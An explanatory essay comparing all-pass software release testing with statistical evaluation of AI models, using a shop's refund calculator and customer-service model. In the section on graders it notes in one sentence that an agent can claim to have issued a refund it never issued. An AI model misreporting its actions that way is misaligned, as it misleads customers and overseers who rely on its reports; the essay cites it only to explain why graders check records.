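# Evaluating AI systems over distributions of inputs, compared with running every test before a software release

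## How software is tested for release and how AI systems are evaluated

Software testing and AI evaluation both provide evidence about a system before people depend on it. In software testing, a team runs a program on chosen inputs, checks each output against the correct one, and commonly releases a new version only if they all match. In an AI evaluation, a team runs a model on a set of inputs, grades the outputs, and reports an aggregate, such as the share of correct answers. Someone then has to decide whether that result is good enough. In both cases, the team tries a limited number of inputs, and the released system will receive many others.

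An online shop can serve as an example for both software testing and AI evaluation. It refunds the full price of anything a customer returns within 30 days of delivery, half the price from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that. The shop uses two pieces of software for refunds. One is a calculator, a few lines of code that work out the refund from the price and the number of days since delivery. The other is a customer-service model, a language model that answers customers' questions about refunds.

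### The calculator and its test suite

A programmer might write the calculator like this:

```
def refund(price, days):
    if days <= 30:
        return price
    if days <= 60:
        return price / 2
    return 0
```

A test case is one input together with a way to decide whether the output is right. For a price of €80 and 10 days, the calculator must return €80. Testers call whatever judges the output the oracle. Here the oracle is an expected number, but *SWEBOK v4*, a reference guide to software engineering, says it can be "any human or mechanical agent". It adds that an oracle sometimes cannot decide, which leaves the result inconclusive. Real tests can be this simple. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in a book on software engineering at Google, describes a test that asks a program to subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the result is −3.

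A set of test cases makes a test suite. A small one for the refund calculator could look like this:

| Price | Days since delivery | Expected refund |
|---|---|---|
| €80 | 10 | €80 |
| €80 | 30 | €80 |
| €80 | 31 | €40 |
| €80 | 60 | €40 |
| €80 | 61 | €0 |

Four of the five cases test the boundaries of the refund policy, where mistakes are most likely. If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `<=` in the first condition, the calculator would refund only €40 on day 30. The second case would fail, and anyone looking at the failure would find the faulty line in seconds.

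Because the tests are themselves code, a computer can run them whenever anyone changes the program, which at Google, according to Bender, can mean thousands of times a day. Much of the value of these repeated runs comes from protecting what already worked. Suppose a colleague adds a rule for sale items and, while rearranging the conditions, makes the calculator pay nothing on day 60. This is a regression, meaning behaviour that was acceptable in the old version but is not in the new one. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2018), from an international board that certifies testers, defines the word as a degradation in quality. The fourth test case fails within moments of the change, even though the colleague was not thinking about day 60.

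In 2005, the team behind the server for Google Search was struggling with its releases. At one point, more than 80% of them contained bugs that affected users and had to be rolled back. The team's technical lead then required every code change to come with tests and had the tests run continuously. Bender reports that within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half, while the number of changes reached record levels. This is one company's account of one team, with no comparison group, but the drop is large and it is plausible that the tests caused it.

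The word "green" comes from the displays that show the results. In *Continuous Integration*, another chapter of the Google book, Tannenbaum describes a system that builds the program and runs the relevant tests after each change, and marks the change green if it passes all of them. Most Google teams assemble their release candidates from the latest green version, even when newer code exists. This practice is close to the all-pass rule, which is to release if and only if every test passes. Google's former certification programme for testing required "no releases with broken tests".

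In practice, teams apply the all-pass rule loosely. Tannenbaum writes that many teams find it extremely difficult to keep every test passing once a suite includes large tests of a whole system, because such tests break easily or become flaky, sometimes passing and sometimes failing for reasons unrelated to the change under test. Teams temporarily disable these tests, file a bug report, and let the release go ahead unless the bug is serious enough to block it. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the board's basic course for testers, treats test results as one contribution to the release decision and includes documenting unresolved defects as part of completing testing. The all-pass rule still constrains releases, since a failed test holds up the release until somebody fixes the problem or takes responsibility for excusing it.

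A green suite establishes only that this version of the refund calculator returns those five outputs on those five inputs. Because the calculator is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), it will return the same outputs tomorrow. But for an item that cost €79.99 and came back on day 45, the code above gives a refund of €39.995, which nobody can pay. The suite passes despite this bug because every case uses a price of €80.

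### The model and its evaluation

The customer-service model has no line of code that corresponds to `days <= 30`. It is a learned system, which means that its behaviour comes from parameters, a very large collection of numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The shop should include its refund policy in the instructions that accompany every question, but the parameters determine what the model does with that policy when a customer writes "it was a birthday present and ive been in hospital, can i still send it back".

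The inputs differ as well. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* gives the example of a hotel-booking site, where the customer picks dates from a calendar and a city from a list, so the engineers can anticipate almost every path. Nobody can list in advance what people will type into a chat box. The article's claim that testing therefore "covers everything" in software like the booking site is too generous, as the €79.99 item shows.

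*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an evaluation in terms familiar to software testers. The team gives the AI an input and applies grading logic to the output to measure success. If the shop collects 500 refund questions as inputs, it also needs a grader, which serves as the evaluation's oracle. A grader can be code, a person, or another language model working from written criteria, and one evaluation can combine these.

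Anthropic outlines a refund task that combines checks by code with judgments by a language model. An agent, a model that can take actions as well as write, must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks the shop's records to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, because an agent can write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. Code also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns of conversation. A second language model reads the exchange and judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

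Graders can make large mistakes. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grader was marking "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these problems and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. An expected value in the calculator's suite can also be wrong, but anyone who knows the refund policy can quickly check all five. A grader that reads free text needs to be checked on a sample of its verdicts, and Anthropic recommends calibrating such graders against human experts.

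A language model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. Hughes (2026), in *Your AI Eval Isn’t a Test. It’s a Measurement*, points out that many systems in production do this even with the randomness setting at zero. For this reason, Anthropic runs several trials of each task. Each task then has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another, whereas a deterministic program would either pass or fail.

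### What "94% correct on 500 questions" means

Suppose the shop runs its model once on each of the 500 questions and the grader accepts 470 of the answers, a score of 94%. Under the all-pass rule, the 30 rejected answers would block the release. But the shop wants to know how often the model will give a bad answer to customers who write in after the release.

The shop's customers ask some questions more often than others. Perhaps 30 in every 100 refund questions are about when the money will arrive, while one in 1,000 is about a present that the recipient wants to return without the buyer finding out. The input distribution is the set of possible inputs together with the probability of each in a stated setting. The 500 questions are a sample, a limited number of inputs used to represent the rest. They are a sample from the distribution of the shop's real traffic if the shop picked them at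 random from that traffic, but if an employee made them up, they are only a sample of what that employee thought of. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from the stated distribution leads to an unacceptable output.

Nobody can observe the failure rate directly, but the shop can estimate it with a random sample and a reliable grader. Here the estimate is 30 out of 500, or 6%. If the next 10,000 questions come from the same distribution, the shop should expect about 600 bad answers. Hughes advises reading any such score as a measurement with a margin of error, because the model's answers vary and the questions are only a sample of the situations it will face. In his own example, a model gets 47 out of 50 questions right. That is 94%, the same as the shop's score, but it is much weaker evidence because the sample is smaller.

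The score also doesn't show which customers will get the bad answers. The 30 failures might be spread across every kind of question, or they might include every question about presents, and the score would be 94% either way. Panayotov (2026), drawing on experience in financial software, similarly argues in *Evals are not tests* that an average over 300 runs cannot settle whether one particular case is safe to close today. His example is a nightly report on an agent that writes up findings. The 300 runs come from six cases, each repeated fifty times, so they are good evidence of how consistently the agent handles those six cases but fairly weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

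Deciding whether to release based on a score therefore takes judgement that isn't needed on release day when every test simply has to pass. Panayotov's team agrees on a minimum score beforehand and rejects any change that pushes the score below it. Anthropic separates evaluations of things the system already does well from evaluations of things it still struggles with. Scores on the first kind should stay close to 100%, and a drop is a warning of a regression, while low scores on the second kind are normal. Single failures are harder to judge. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* describes a team that has one report of a toxic output, cannot reproduce it, and has to decide whether it is a fluke or a reason to stop the launch. One confirmed wrong output from the calculator is a bug, and the release can wait for the fix. The shop already knows of 30 wrong outputs from its model, so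 it has to consider how harmful such answers are and how often they will occur.

Skipping the measurement is worse. Hughes advised a major retailer against releasing a customer chatbot that people had only tried out informally. The retailer released it anyway. The chatbot drew customers away from the search and recommendation systems that the company had spent years tuning, sales suffered, and the company withdrew it. An accuracy score might not have prevented this, since Hughes attributes the trouble to customers leaving those systems rather than to false answers. The retailer would also have had to measure purchases.

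One product can use both practices. The shop could have the model work out what the customer wants and leave the sum to the calculator. The calculator would then have to pass every test in its suite, while the model's reading of messages would get a score. Panayotov recommends this division, arguing that anything that must always hold, such as refusing a payment above the limit, belongs in ordinary tested code outside the model, and that the evaluation should cover the behaviour that remains inside it. Hughes, although he insists on measurement, agrees that a single evaluation question can be pass or fail and that a set of them can gate a release.

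### Running every test and trying every input

"We ran all the tests" can mean that every case in a planned suite has run and has a verdict, which is testing to completion. A listener may instead take it to mean that the team has tried every possible input, which is exhaustive testing. The calculator's suite runs to completion in well under a second, but it tries only five of the tens of millions of possible combinations of price and day. The model's evaluation is also complete once each of the 500 answers has a grade.

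The testing profession does not claim to check software fully, but people who compare the two practices often slip from the first meaning to the second and so imply that ordinary software was fully checked before AI. ISTQB teaches beginners that testing everything is not feasible except in trivial cases, and that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove their absence. *SWEBOK v4* defines testing as using a finite set of test cases selected from a usually infinite range of possible executions.

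Both practices leave nearly all inputs untested, but they give different grounds for predicting what will happen on those inputs. No test covers an €83 item returned on day 12, but anyone who reads the code can see that the line that handled €80 on day 10 will handle this too, so the earlier pass is a good reason to expect the right refund. The same reader might also have caught the problem with €79.99, where the code divides an odd number of cents by two. For the 501st question to the customer-service model, the shop cannot point to a line of code that this question shares with the 470 that went well. The shop instead has an estimated failure rate of 6%, which applies to the new question only if it comes from the same distribution as the other 500.

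## Exhaustive testing and what lets a finite test suite stand in for it

The surest way to find out how a program handles an input is to run it on that input. Exhaustive testing does this for every possible input, so testers don't have to predict how the program will handle any of them. Whether this is practical depends on how many inputs there are and how fast a computer can run each one and check the result.

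### How far exhaustive testing reaches

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) estimated how long it would take to test every possible input to a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each integer can take 2^27 values, about 134 million, so there are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, trying every pair would take about 11,400 years, and Dijkstra's own figure is more than 10,000. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed about 16,000 multiplications a second and arrived at 30,000 years.

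Faster hardware has since made it feasible to test this circuit exhaustively. A processor core that does a billion multiplications a second would need about seven months, and a thousand such cores would need five hours. But processors now multiply 64-bit integers, which have 2^128 possible input pairs, and even a million of those cores would need about 10^16 years to test them all.

Dijkstra argues that all of the circuit's possible multiplications must be right, even though it will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones a program will need. A programmer who writes `price * quantity` has no particular numbers in mind. Large programs make the demand stricter. If a program has N components and each is right with probability p, the whole program is right with a probability of about p^N. With a thousand components that are each 99.9% certain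 to be right, that probability is only 37%.

Testers who treat the circuit as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, can only sample, and a sample may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. In the lecture, Dijkstra concluded that confidence has to come from the structure of the mechanism, which one studies until convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". He hoped that well-structured programs might eventually need no tests, but admitted that the reasoning often grows too long and that bugs then remain.

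Some real programs have few enough inputs to test every one. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test environment that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used on a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core. The oracle, an executable version of a formal specification, took most of that time; the algorithm alone could run about a million cases a second. Ashmore estimates that in 24 hours a 32-core machine could exhaustively test software that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags.

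Those inputs total 27 bits, so there are 2^27 combinations, which is the number of values that one of Dijkstra's two integers can take. At 32 × 320 = 10,240 cases a second, the run would finish in under four hours. Adding a fourth 8-bit integer would multiply the number of cases by 256, and the run would take 39 days.

Ashmore also suggests limiting exhaustive testing to the inputs that matter most. Suppose a monitor has to put a machine into a safe state under certain conditions, and only a few million inputs meet those conditions. A team can test all of them to rule out a missed shutdown, provided the test hardware behaves like the real hardware and the requirements are right. The team would still have to consider the harm from unnecessary shutdowns.

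The shop's refund calculator is small enough to test exhaustively. With prices up to €1,000 in whole cents and 0 to 365 days since delivery, it has about 37 million inputs, which would take an hour to test at the speed of Ashmore's 32 cores. The run would include the €79.99 item returned on day 45, but it would expose the half-cent refund only if the oracle checked that refunds were whole numbers of cents. Entering 37 million expected refunds by hand is impractical, so the oracle has to be a rule or a second program, and a second program that also divides the price by two would produce the same half-cent refund.

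The customer-service model has too many possible prompts to test them all. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens, roughly the length of one short question. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^60 made sense, 10^40 would remain. A computer that had checked a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27.

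### Inputs that pass or fail together

A programmer who stops after five tests assumes that inputs the code handles the same way will pass or fail together. If that is true, one test can stand in for a whole group of inputs.

Suppose the shop also sells wine, and a few lines of code check the customer's age in whole years:

```
def may_buy_wine(age):
    if age >= 18:
        return True
    return False
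```

Three tests seem to be enough. The code must refuse a customer aged 17 and accept customers aged 18 and 40. The first two tests check the boundary, catching the mistakes `age >= 17` and `age > 18`, and the third catches `age == 18`. A single comparison decides every case and gives the same result for 41 as for 40, so nobody needs to test 41.

This conclusion also depends on somebody reading the line of code, which rules out strange programs that would pass the same tests. If the programmer had written `age != 17`, the code would pass all three tests but allow a ten-year-old to buy wine. A fourth test at age 10 would catch that mistake, but for any finite set of tests there is some program that passes them all and fails elsewhere.

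Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, tried to say exactly when passing a set of tests would prove a program correct. They considered test criteria, rules for what counts as a thorough set of tests, such as "every statement runs at least once". Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, summarise the two properties that the theory asks of a criterion:

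- It is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that a program which passes one of them passes every other.
- It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal the error.

Suppose a criterion is both valid and reliable, and a program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program contained an error, it would fail at least one test set that satisfies the criterion, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail every such set, because the criterion is reliable. Since the program passed one, it contains no error.

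In theory, then, testing can show the absence of bugs, but it is hard to know whether a criterion has the two properties. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion satisfies both. Oddly, the definitions also let a criterion count as reliable because it misses an error every time. If a program has a single error and the criterion isn't valid for that program, no test set that satisfies the criterion reveals the error, so every such set passes.

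Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, turned from whole criteria to groups of inputs. They call a group revealing if its members all pass or all fail. In the wine example, ages 18 and over form one such group, and ages below 18 form another.

The refund calculator shows how easily a group can look revealing when it isn't. One line of code handles every return from day 31 to day 60, but a test with an €80.00 item passes and one with a €79.99 item fails. Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that running every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough. Splitting the prices into even and odd numbers of cents would fix the grouping here, but that is much easier to think of after someone has found the bug.

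Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, argue that whenever a program fails in use, one can say afterwards that a finer grouping would have separated the failing inputs from the passing ones. They compare this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. Perfect groups would not solve the problem either. To know that a group contains no failing input hidden among the passing ones, a tester has to show that the program never gives a wrong output for any input in the group, which is already a proof of correctness and makes the test redundant.

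Hamlet and Taylor also used simulations to compare testing a fixed number of inputs from each group with testing the same total number picked at random. In their variations on an earlier model by Duran and Ntafos, random testing was always at least 80% as likely to find a failure as testing by group. Grouping had a clear advantage only when some groups failed much more often than the rest, meaning that testers already suspected where the bugs were. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend extra tests for code that was written by the least experienced programmer or that makes its designer uneasy. They calculate that passing one test in each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that the program fails less often than about once in 25 uses.

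That last figure applies to someone who knows nothing about the code beyond the test results. Anyone who has read the age check has much better grounds for trusting it than three passed tests could give, and it would be silly to ignore those grounds. But the argument does show that a small suite is persuasive to the extent that somebody understands the code well enough to say which inputs it handles the same way, and in a program of a million lines that understanding is patchy.

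### The strictest suites: software for aircraft

Aviation has the most demanding version of testing to completion, set out in DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA issued in 2011. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts the standard in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as one way to show that aircraft software complies with the rules. A manufacturer may choose another way, but a manufacturer that follows DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level. The levels run from A to D, and level A is for software whose failure could prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

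*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains testing under the previous edition, DO-178B, whose levels the FAA regards as consistent with the current ones. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, for both normal and abnormal conditions, and check that every requirement has tests. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the program's internal parts that those tests exercise.

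The two steps catch different mistakes. If the programmers forgot to implement a requirement, its test fails. If the program contains code that isn't needed for any requirement, the coverage measurement shows that no test has run it, and the engineers have to find out why it is there. They aren't supposed to write a test to fit that code, because the expected result in such a test tends to be whatever the code already does.

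The coverage a program needs depends on its level. For levels A to C, the tests must run every statement. Levels A and B also require decision coverage, where the tests must make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the shop gives a full refund if an item comes back within 30 days or is faulty. Three tests satisfy MC/DC:

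| Within 30 days | Faulty | Full refund |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

The outcome changes between the first and third tests, which differ only in timing, and between the second and third, which differ only in whether the item is faulty. The first and third tests are enough for decision coverage, but neither involves a faulty item, so both would still pass if a programmer had left out the rule about faults.

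Testing every combination of inputs to a decision with n inputs would take 2^n tests, while MC/DC can require as few as n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues report that more than nine in ten logical expressions in level A software from five airborne systems had only one or two conditions, but two expressions had 36 or more. A decision with 36 inputs has about 69 billion combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. MC/DC could require only 37 tests for the same decision.

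Even this leaves nearly all inputs untested. The refund calculator's five test cases run every line and take every decision both ways. Because each decision has only one condition, they also satisfy MC/DC, yet they miss the half-cent refund. An aviation team would probably find the bug anyway, because someone would have had to write down whether refunds must be whole cents, and that requirement would then need a test. The industry relies on structural coverage partly because it has nothing better. Hayhurst and colleagues consider it "fraught with danger" to draw conclusions without trying every possible input, and they think nobody has found an objective way to measure software quality by testing.

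### Why the premise fails for learned systems

All of this depends on a program having parts that some inputs use and others don't. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from aviation companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a neural network to some degree. A single test case can therefore achieve 100% structural coverage, which makes the measure useless. Tracing requirements also fails, because an engineer can trace a requirement to a line of code but not to particular parameters in a network.

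The shop's customer-service model is in the same position. The first question would use nearly all the code that runs the model, because the program does the same kinds of multiplication and addition whatever the customer asks. The parameters determine how the answers differ, and nobody can tell from them which questions the model will handle alike.

Aviation regulators have responded cautiously. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the European regulator, will at first accept no machine learning in components at the two most critical levels. In the United States, the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. This is a level D function, and the pilot makes the decision. For machine learning in general, the FAA expects evidence such as a statistical measure of the expected error, a confidence level, and how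 sensitive the output is to changes in the input. Such evidence is more like the results of an AI evaluation than a list of the code branches covered by tests.

An international working group is writing a joint standard, ED-324, whose first edition is meant to cover only the two less critical levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but in June 2026 the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body involved, still listed it as under development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report from the same month, recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.

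With no branches to group questions by, the shop could try to group them by meaning. "Can I return this after 29 days?" and "it's been 29 days, is it too late to send it back?" mean the same thing, and a human employee would answer both the same way. The shop has to measure whether the model gets both right.

Researchers have measured how sensitive language models are to wording and layout by varying these in benchmark questions while keeping the meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) reports that changing only formatting details, such as separators and spacing, shifted the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. That model is small and now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi et al., 2025) tested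 34 models on paraphrased questions from six common benchmarks. Scores dropped significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

Part of the effect comes from the graders. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation arose because rigid grading methods rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The variation fell substantially when a language model judged the answers instead. The same kind of mistake lowered Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench, and it suggests that some published figures exaggerate how erratic the models are.

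So questions with the same meaning tend to pass or fail together, and a good answer to one is evidence about the others. But it is weaker evidence than a passed test for the 40-year-old wine buyer. The shop has to estimate how often rewording a question turns a good answer into a bad one, which requires a sample with varied wording.

### Proof as a substitute for testing

A mathematical proof can establish a conclusion about infinitely many inputs without testing each one, so one could object that AI developers should prove their systems safe rather than sample their behavior. In ordinary software, proof and testing can work together. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes dividing the inputs into classes, proving rather than assuming that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for all of them, and then testing one member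 of each class.

Researchers can also prove properties of neural networks. A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs defined by inequalities, and a condition on the outputs. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it. Because it analyzes whole ranges of numbers at once, it doesn't need to run the network on each input.

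*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), a well-known early success, studied 45 small networks from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both. One property it checked was that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds, which no finite number of tests could exhaust.

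Later verifiers can check some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually for narrower properties. For example, they might prove that one picture's label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Such a proof doesn't cover other pictures or show that the label is correct. Large language models have billions of parameters, so size is still an obstacle, though better methods and faster computers may help.

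A harder problem is deciding what to prove. In Wayne's words, "You prove conformance to specification", and a specification can be wrong. His example is a function that finds an item in a list and returns the element just before it. The first version failed when the item was at the start of the list, so he changed it to return the last element in that case, and changed the specification to match. The new specification was only three lines long, but it contained a mistake. Given the list a, r, x, r and the item x, the function correctly returned r, but because r was also the last element, the specification wrongly required x to be at the start. The proof tool could not verify the code, and Wayne noticed the mistake only when checking the essay for errors.

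Wayne also complains that proving a program correct takes orders of magnitude more work than running some tests. That objection is much weaker in 2026, because AI systems have made machine-checked proofs much less work to produce. But a proof needs an exact statement of what it is meant to establish. A mathematical conjecture is such a statement, and a program can check every step of its proof. The shop has no exact statement of what makes an answer to an upset customer accurate, clear and fair. It can't even give a verifier a formula for all the ways to ask about a 29-day-old parcel. The shop could list a thousand of them, but then it might as well run the model on all thousand and grade the answers.

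An AI system could draft a specification, but somebody would still have to check that it captured what the shop wanted. They would probably do so by looking at sample answers and seeing whether the specification classified them correctly, which is much the same work as checking a grader.

Proof is more useful for the ordinary code around the model. The shop could prove that its payment program never refunds more than the customer paid, whatever request the model sends. The statement fits on one line, and the proof would hold for all 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens because it depends only on the payment program. The model could still tell a customer on day 29 that the deadline had passed.

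## The distribution of inputs an evaluation measures

The customer-service model's failure rate depends on what customers type, unlike a proof about the payment program. With the same parameters, the model might fail on 6% of the questions in an ordinary week and on half of the questions written to confuse it. A failure rate therefore means little unless readers know which inputs it covers and how probable each one is.

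### The failure rate as an average

Let D be the input distribution, so that D(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and let p(x) be the probability that the model responds to x with an unacceptable output. The failure rate is the average of p(x), with each input weighted by its probability:

failure rate on D = Σ D(x) × p(x), summed over all inputs x

Because the model may answer the same question differently each time, p(x) is an average too. If M(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, and the failure indicator f(x, y) is 1 for an unacceptable output and 0 for an acceptable one, then:

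p(x) = Σ M(y|x) × f(x, y), summed over all outputs y

The failure rate is the probability that the model fails, given a random input from D and a random output from the model for that input. Suppose 30% of the shop's questions are about when the money will arrive, and the model gets 1% of those wrong. Another 60% are about deadlines and amounts, with 5% wrong, and the remaining 10% are about everything else, with 27% wrong. Multiplying each share by its error rate and adding the results gives a failure rate of 0.3% + 3% + 2.7% = 6%.

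For the refund calculator, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so its failure rate is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines the failure probability of an ordinary program this way. The calculator fails whenever an item whose price is an odd number of cents is returned between day 31 and day 60. Two shops running the same code can therefore have different failure rates. If a tenth of each shop's returns arrive in that period, the rate is 10% at a shop whose prices all end in 99 cents and zero at a shop that charges whole euros.

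*Beyond the Singular* (2025) similarly treats a language model's benchmark score as an estimate of an average probability over prompts, and counts settings such as randomness as part of the model. The shop's instructions should also count as part of the system being evaluated, so if an employee rewrites them, the old 6% describes a system the shop no longer runs.

### A fixed list and the population it stands for

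The shop can read its 94% as a fact about those 500 questions or as an estimate for all the questions customers might ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-3. In the formula above, D for benchmark accuracy assigns a probability of 1/500 to each of the 500 questions and zero to every other question, while D for generalized accuracy must cover the whole population.

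The best estimate may be 94% in both cases, but the uncertainty differs. Running each question a thousand times would measure the benchmark accuracy precisely but, as with Panayotov's six repeated cases, would provide little information about accuracy on other questions.

Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. One model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the other might have done better on a new set of similar questions. Concluding that the first model is better at science therefore requires evidence about generalized accuracy.

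Models with the same average score can also fail in different ways. Several models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about small tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that the models' results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same problem, and more between problems, than their results on the logic task. At the extreme of this pattern, a model would always get 83 out of 100 questions right and always get the other 17 wrong. At the opposite extreme, it would have an 83% chance of getting each question right, so asking again would often fix a wrong answer.

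Results on a fixed list are a poor guide to accuracy on the population if the model was trained on that list. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) attributes part of current benchmark scores to memorised questions and answers, and compares the model to a student who received the exam questions in advance. Such a model's benchmark accuracy is correct for that benchmark, but its generalized accuracy is probably lower. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The shop could cause the same problem itself if an employee kept adjusting the model's instructions until it did well on those 500 questions.

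Sometimes the shop cares about a fixed list. Its lawyers might write down 40 requests that the model must always refuse, such as a request for another customer's address. An average is a bad summary of these results, because a model that refuses 39 of the 40 scores 97.5% even if the one it answers leaks an address. Running each request once is also too little. If the model complies with a request 5% of the time, it has a 95% chance of passing a single trial, and the shop would need about 60 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once. If the shop also wants the model to refuse the same requests in other words, the 40 are again a sample from a larger population.

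### Testing software the way people use it

Engineers tested software against a distribution of use long before language models existed. John Musa built a practice called software reliability engineering around the operational profile, which *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In practice, it is a list of the tasks a system performs, with the probability of each.

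StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* describes Fone Follower, a service that forwards calls to whatever number the subscriber has entered, which Musa adapted from a real AT&T project. Processing fax calls accounted for 17% of its use, so testers gave that task 85 of the 500 test cases. Within each task, they chose among groups of inputs, such as numbers in the local calling area, with equal probability. The testers therefore had data on how often each task occurred, but assumed for convenience that the groups of inputs within a task were equally common.

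Musa writes that finding out how often people use each function is usually not difficult, because the business side of a company often has the data. But Frankl and colleagues say that even a crude profile takes considerable effort, and that one covering every individual input is often infeasible. The shop can sample its customers' actual messages without first estimating the probability of each.

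IBM's Cleanroom method took the idea further. Factory inspectors sample items because no two are quite the same, but every copy of a program is identical, so testers can sample uses of the program instead (Linger, 1993, *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*). In one simplified example, users update records 32% of the time, delete them 14%, query them 46% and print them 8%. The tester draws random two-digit numbers and reads 00–31 as an update, 32–45 as a deletion, 46–91 as a query and 92–99 as a print command. The numbers 29, 11, 47, 52, 26 and 94 produce a test of two updates, two queries, another update and a print command, in that order.

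This matters because some bugs cause far more failures than others. Linger reports that fewer than 3% of errors caused nearly two-thirds of the failures in large systems. *Guidelines for statistical testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) cites a study by Adams in which about 30% of the faults would each have shown up less than once in 5,000 years of use. A tester could fix many of those faults without any customer noticing. Random tests drawn from the operational profile tend to find the frequent failures first.

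There is less evidence that the practice improves products. Musa reports that customers' problem reports about an AT&T switching system fell by a factor of ten between two releases. However, Musa taught a course in the method and doesn't rule out other changes between the releases as the cause.

### Whether a deterministic program can have a failure rate

Some engineers reject the idea of a failure rate for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software doesn't corrode or wear out as metal parts do. In their view, a program is right or wrong, and its reliability is "either a '1' or a '0'".

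Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, agree that the program is deterministic, but attribute the randomness to its environment, because nobody knows which input will come next. If the inputs arrive independently and with stable probabilities, the failures form a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of a biased coin. For example, in the shop where every price ends in 99 cents, the next return entered into the refund calculator has a 10% chance of triggering the half-cent bug, even though the code is deterministic.

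Ladkin and Littlewood are right about this, and the basic objection is even weaker for a language model whose answers vary. But Daniels and Tudor also give examples in which the probability of failure changes, and these are harder to answer.

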